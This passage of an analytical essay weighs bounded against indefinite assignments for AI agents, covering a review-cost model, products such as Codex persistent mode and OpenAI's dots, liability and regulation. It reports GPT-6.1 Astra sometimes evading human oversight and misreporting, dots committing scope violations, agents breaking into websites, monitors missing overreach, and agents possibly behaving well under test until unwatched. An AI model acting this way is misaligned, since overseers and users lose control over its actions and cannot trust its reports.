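In the model, a careless rival who skips the ten-day reviews saves 20 a day at first. But her losses keep growing, and by day 20 they equal what the careful owner has spent on reviews and faults together. With the more reliable agent, skipping reviews saves only 2 a day, which is unlikely to decide who stays in business, but the rival stays ahead for 200 days. If she cuts her prices in that time, or raises money from investors who look only at this year's profit, the careful owner may go out of business before the rival does.

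The losses from a fault may also stop growing. An agent that overpays for milk can only overpay for as much milk as the shop buys. Suppose the losses rise by 4 a day as before but level off at 30 a day. Never reviewing the agent then costs 30 a day in the long run. If a review costs 200, every schedule of reviews costs more than that, so a sensible owner would give the agent an endless assignment. If a review cost 50, she could review every five days for a total of 20 a day and would be better off keeping the bounded assignment. For faults of this kind, whether owners use bounded assignments at all can depend on the price of a review.

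### Losses the owner doesn't count

The calculation covers only losses that the owner notices and pays for. A rare disaster, such as a batch of food that poisons customers, might cost 2 million. Suppose the chance of it on any given day grows by one in a million for each day since the last review, because the agent has had longer to drift from the hygiene rules. This adds 2 to h, raising it from 4 to 6 and shortening the best term from 10 days to about 8.

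The owner is unlikely to make that adjustment from experience. With ten-day terms, the disaster would happen to a single shop about once in 550 years, but a company supplying agents to 10,000 shops would expect one about every three weeks. The supplier, or an insurer, is much better placed than the owner to know the right term.

The owner also may not be able to pay for the disaster. If the business has 50,000 and goes bankrupt, she can lose only that much, and the poisoned customers bear the rest of the loss. The risk then adds 0.05 to her h instead of 2.

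Ordinary harm to outsiders has the same effect. Suppose losses grow by 4 each day, and the owner bears 1 of that while other people bear 3, for example because the agent's late-night deliveries keep the neighbours awake. She will choose a term of 20 days, which costs her 20 a day. Counting everyone's losses, that term costs 50 a day, and the best term would be 10 days. Competition doesn't correct this, because a rival who took the neighbours' losses into account would only raise her own costs.

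### Who sets the finish line and who picks the next task

Agent products already differ in how much the customer decides. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* sorts them by who decides when the agent next runs and who writes its task list. A similar division is better suited to bounded assignments, sorting products by who sets the end point and who picks the next task. Several of the examples come from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

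| Product | What ends the work | Who picks the next task |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tasks, such as Codex Automations and Perplexity Tasks | Each run ends by itself, but the schedule continues | The user |
| Goal modes in Codex and Claude Code | The agent meets a criterion the user stated | The agent, on the way to the criterion |
| Persistent mode in Codex (unreleased) | The user puts the agent to sleep | The agent, within the user's authorisation |
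| OpenAI's dots | The user steps in | The user or the agent, within rules |

A scheduled task can be an indefinite assignment made of short jobs. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* gives the example of an agent that wakes every thirty minutes, checks a user's messages for any that need an answer, and drafts replies. The user doesn't have to set an end date, and keeps control by approving replies before they are sent.

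Goal modes have a defined end. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent rewrites a software library in another language, and the work is ready for review when the new version passes the old version's tests. OpenAI calls "Implement the plan in this Markdown file" a weak goal because it gives the agent nothing to check its work against. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* recommends dividing open-ended work into checkpoints that the agent can finish and verify. Each checkpoint should be small enough to complete in one go, and the agent should fix any failure before moving on.

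OpenAI's advice is good evidence for bounded assignments because it is meant to help customers get better results, not mainly to keep agents safe. A defined end point makes an agent more useful when someone can write a good test of whether the work is done. Such tests are common in software but rare in running a shop. For example, "Have 3,000 in the account on 30 November" is easy to check, but an agent could meet it by selling shelves the shop needs to stay in business.

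Companies also sell agents for ongoing jobs that divide naturally into smaller tasks. In July, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, which gives businesses agents that answer questions, resolve issues, take approved actions and pass on what they can't handle. Customer service continues indefinitely, as a series of problems that each end. This is close to what Drexler had in mind, and it suits work that arrives in separate pieces.

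### Persistent mode

Persistent mode would let Codex work without a set end point. The magazine WIRED reported on 27 August 2026 that it had found the option in Codex's public code, according to *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* (2026). Test versions of the software were just beginning to circulate. The option appears in the menu where users choose the model's reasoning effort, with the label "Continue working until put to sleep."

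*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* describes the instructions OpenAI wrote for the mode and merged into the public code in late August. When the software calls an agent again after it has finished its task, and there is no new request, the agent should look for useful follow-up work. Before going back to sleep, it records its goal, recent status, completion criteria and next check time. It wakes every one to three minutes while work is active and waits longer when progress slows.

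Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a faulty test. The agent repairs it and then, without another request, keeps checking whether the change passes the project's automatic tests. If it notices two similar faults in the same file, it has to stop and ask before changing them, because the user authorised only one repair. OpenAI's instructions include the sentence "Persistence does not broaden that scope."

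The mode makes an agent's assignment longer but does not authorize it to do more. It is uncertain whether a model would still keep to the limits on its authority in its third month, since they can drop out of its notes. The instructions also forbid an agent to end a monitoring task early, so if someone asks it to watch a website and then forgets, it could keep watching indefinitely.

Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* describes a related feature in which the agent would create follow-up tasks for itself. According to Infobae's *OpenAI prepara una IA capaz de trabajar durante horas o días* (2026), these tasks should stay closely related to the one it was already doing, and the agent should send unprompted messages sparingly. An agent that checks whether its own repair worked is doing its job, but if it follows each "closely related" task with another, it could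 end up doing work that has little to do with the first task.

Infobae reports that OpenAI has confirmed it is experimenting with the mode but told reporters it had no plans to launch it soon. In early September, requests from the software to OpenAI's servers still marked the setting as disabled. News outlets had reported no launch by early October 2026.

Cost may be one reason for the delay. Infobae notes that an agent that runs for days uses a lot of computing power, and expects OpenAI to limit the mode to certain kinds of task. *Fix the Code* warns that the cost of monitoring has no natural upper limit, because the model decides how often to check. A term with a fixed budget would let customers predict their bills, which is a commercial reason to keep such terms.

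### An always-on agent reaches the market

While Persistent mode stayed switched off, OpenAI launched a broader product. *Introducing dots* (29 September 2026) presents a line of "always-on agents built to handle everything." Each dot has its own cloud computer and can use the apps its user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says dots take on "ongoing responsibility", while users give them goals and define what they may do on their own. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI unveils ‘Dots’ AI agents just a day after delaying model*, Sam Altman said a user could give a dot a responsibility and let it keep working. An ordinary subscriber can therefore buy something close to an indefinite assignment.

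OpenAI limits what a dot may do rather than how long it may work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that a dot without a task does "proactive research" in the background using the user's apps. During that time it can read but can't send messages, change anything in the apps or control a computer. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* gives an example from testing, in which a dot noticed that its user had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice and sent it once the user had approved. Dots have built-in rules about when to ask, and users can add their own. Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf* reports that dots must get explicit consent before they change a password or permanently delete data.

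This arrangement answers part of Gwern's argument. The dot can look for useful work all night without waiting for anyone, and its user has to act only when the dot is about to do something with consequences. The arrangement leaves open what happens as users write rules that let the dot do more alone. Someone who has approved fifty invoices may well tell it to send the next fifty by itself.

If the shutdown timer in OpenAI's *Model Spec* applies to dots, a responsibility should lapse unless the user confirms it. OpenAI launched dots for people on its more expensive subscriptions, however, and subscriptions usually renew unless the customer cancels. Each request to confirm a responsibility also gives the customer a chance to decide that she no longer needs the agent, so a supplier that charges for continued use has a reason to make renewal as easy to overlook as possible.

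### What customers seem to want

OpenAI was responding to rivals. Gizmodo traces the popularity of always-on assistants to an agent called OpenClaw and reports that Microsoft has announced an always-on assistant too. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the app for Meta's agent, Muse, was downloaded about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express. Downloads of a free app show that people are curious about such agents, but not how many gave Muse a standing responsibility or whether those who did kept the arrangement for a month.

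Some customers want agents that stop less often. Gizmodo reports that users complain Codex shuts off by itself, often before it has finished. Developers could fix that problem and still give agents assignments with a defined end.

An earlier product suggests that people can tire of an agent that chooses its own work. In September 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse, which prepared a personal briefing for each user every morning without being asked. OpenAI retired it on 17 June 2026. *Fix the Code* attributes the failure to Pulse returning to matters users had settled weeks before, judging poorly when to interrupt, and giving people more to read instead of getting things done for them. Its useful parts survived in scheduled tasks and web monitoring that users set up themselves. However, Pulse could only write briefings, and people might place more value on a dot that sends a forgotten invoice.

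Current models find it hard to know when to step in. *Fix the Code* cites ProAgentBench, a test built from more than 28,000 real events. The best model judged correctly only 64.4% of the time whether to offer help at that moment. An agent that woke every minute would make 1,440 such judgements a day. Even if it did something harmful only once in 10,000 wakes, it would do so about once a week.

Figures on actual use are older than these products. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it stopped. A typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. In January 2026, only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, and a few months earlier that threshold was under 25 minutes. The threshold rose steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that models could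 already handle more independence than people gave them.

Most of this work took far less time than any term in the table above. But a user may restart the agent on the same project a minute later, and keep doing so for a year.

The same research shows how people's supervision changes with practice. New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. If watching catches as many faults as approving each action, it makes reviews cheaper, and under the model above, cheaper reviews are a reason to hold them often.

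A review that takes less effort may also catch fewer problems. *Fix the Code* reports, citing Anthropic's engineering blog, that users approve 93% of permission requests, and that an automatic checker that took over this job missed 17% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. The 93% could mean that nearly all the requests were reasonable or that people had stopped reading them. The model assumes that a review resets the losses to zero, but a review that takes almost no effort because nobody reads anything won't do that.

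No one has yet shown that assignments without an end date are profitable, either. The agent-run shop and café described earlier lost money, and a personal assistant that runs errands is much easier to sell than a manager.

### When an agent exceeds its scope

OpenAI gave up a commercial opportunity in September 2026 partly because a model didn't reliably stay within its limits. The day before it launched dots, it announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, whose problems with scope and accurate reporting are described earlier. Eastern Eye, relaying Reuters, reported that the model could sometimes evade human oversight in internal tests.

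Dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra instead. At the launch, Altman described Astra as the company's model that most closely follows human directions, Mint reports. He was presenting obedience as a reason to buy, which makes commercial sense for an agent with access to someone's email and passwords. A more capable model that exceeded its limits could be worth less to the customer than a weaker one that stayed within them.

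The older model has this problem too. OpenAI tested dots on series of tasks in which their authorisation changed along the way, and according to Mint it found some scope violations that it rated as moderately severe, but no severe ones and no data theft. Authorisation also changes when an owner narrows a mandate at renewal, so these failures matter more for long assignments than for single errands.

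OpenAI's decision to hold back its GPT-6.1 Astra model gives supporters of bounded assignments only limited evidence that the market punishes agents that exceed their authority. OpenAI made the decision while its agents were getting unusual public attention, after they had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government website. A company might decide differently when its agents were getting less attention, or if it were further behind its rivals. OpenAI also held back only the model, and began selling its always-on product the next day.

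*Fix the Code* notes that OpenAI's incident report lists endless persistence at seemingly impossible tasks as one of four kinds of misaligned behaviour. Customers who complain that an agent gives up too soon are asking for more persistence. Developers have to provide it without also producing an agent that tries to bypass restrictions when they block its work.

### Liability, audits and limits on long-term planners

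Liability can make a firm count losses it would otherwise leave to other people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If courts treat agents the same way, the owner in the earlier example will have to pay for all the harm her agent does to the neighbours. Her best term then falls from 20 days back to 10, without a law limiting terms.

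The case concerned a small sum and a company that could easily pay. Liability works less well when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay, when it spreads thinly over thousands of people, or when no one can trace it to the agent. Compulsory insurance would help with the first problem, because an insurer that covered thousands of shops would see the rare disasters and could charge more for longer assignments.

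Some laws already set something like a renewal date. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool for certain hiring decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The shop agent Luna might have needed such an audit if it had been hiring there.

Compliance seems to have been poor. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked at 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. They couldn't say how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer can decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. A general rule about renewing agents' mandates would have the same problem if firms could decide for themselves whether they had an agent.

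Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, they will require that the people overseeing such a system can stop it. This lets a principal end an assignment but doesn't make the assignment end if she does nothing.

A legal maximum term would stop the careless rival from gaining by skipping reviews, as she could if each firm set its own term. The law wouldn't need to find the exact best term, though lawmakers would have reason to set different terms for a bakery and a power station. If the law required reviews every 5 days when every 10 would have been best, each shop in the earlier example, which makes 100 a day, would pay an extra 10 a day.

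Michael Cohen, who designed the sealed-room agent described earlier, wants stronger limits for the most capable systems. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), he and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell consider "long-term planning agents", systems designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to do more for a goal over a long period. Cohen and his colleagues argue that nobody can test a sufficiently capable one both safely and informatively. The test is dangerous if the agent has a chance to do serious harm, and if it has no such chance, it may recognise this and behave well until it does. They conclude that governments should not permit developers to build such agents, and should control the resources needed to do so.

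The proposal depends on how a system plans, so it wouldn't cover every indefinite assignment. It would cover an agent trained to maximise a shop's profit over ten years, if the agent were capable enough. It probably wouldn't cover one trained a step at a time on an overseer's approval, as in MONA, even if that agent ran the shop for ten years. A dot with an "ongoing responsibility" is harder to classify. Customers can't tell from the product how far ahead its training rewarded it for planning, so regulators would need to see the training records.

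Customers would lose little from such a ban if Drexler is right that bounded services could do the same work as agents. But if Gwern is right, the ban would forbid the most profitable kind of AI, and firms and governments would have strong reasons to evade it or move development elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues' controls on computing power and other resources are meant to catch developers who try, but they would work only in countries that adopted them.
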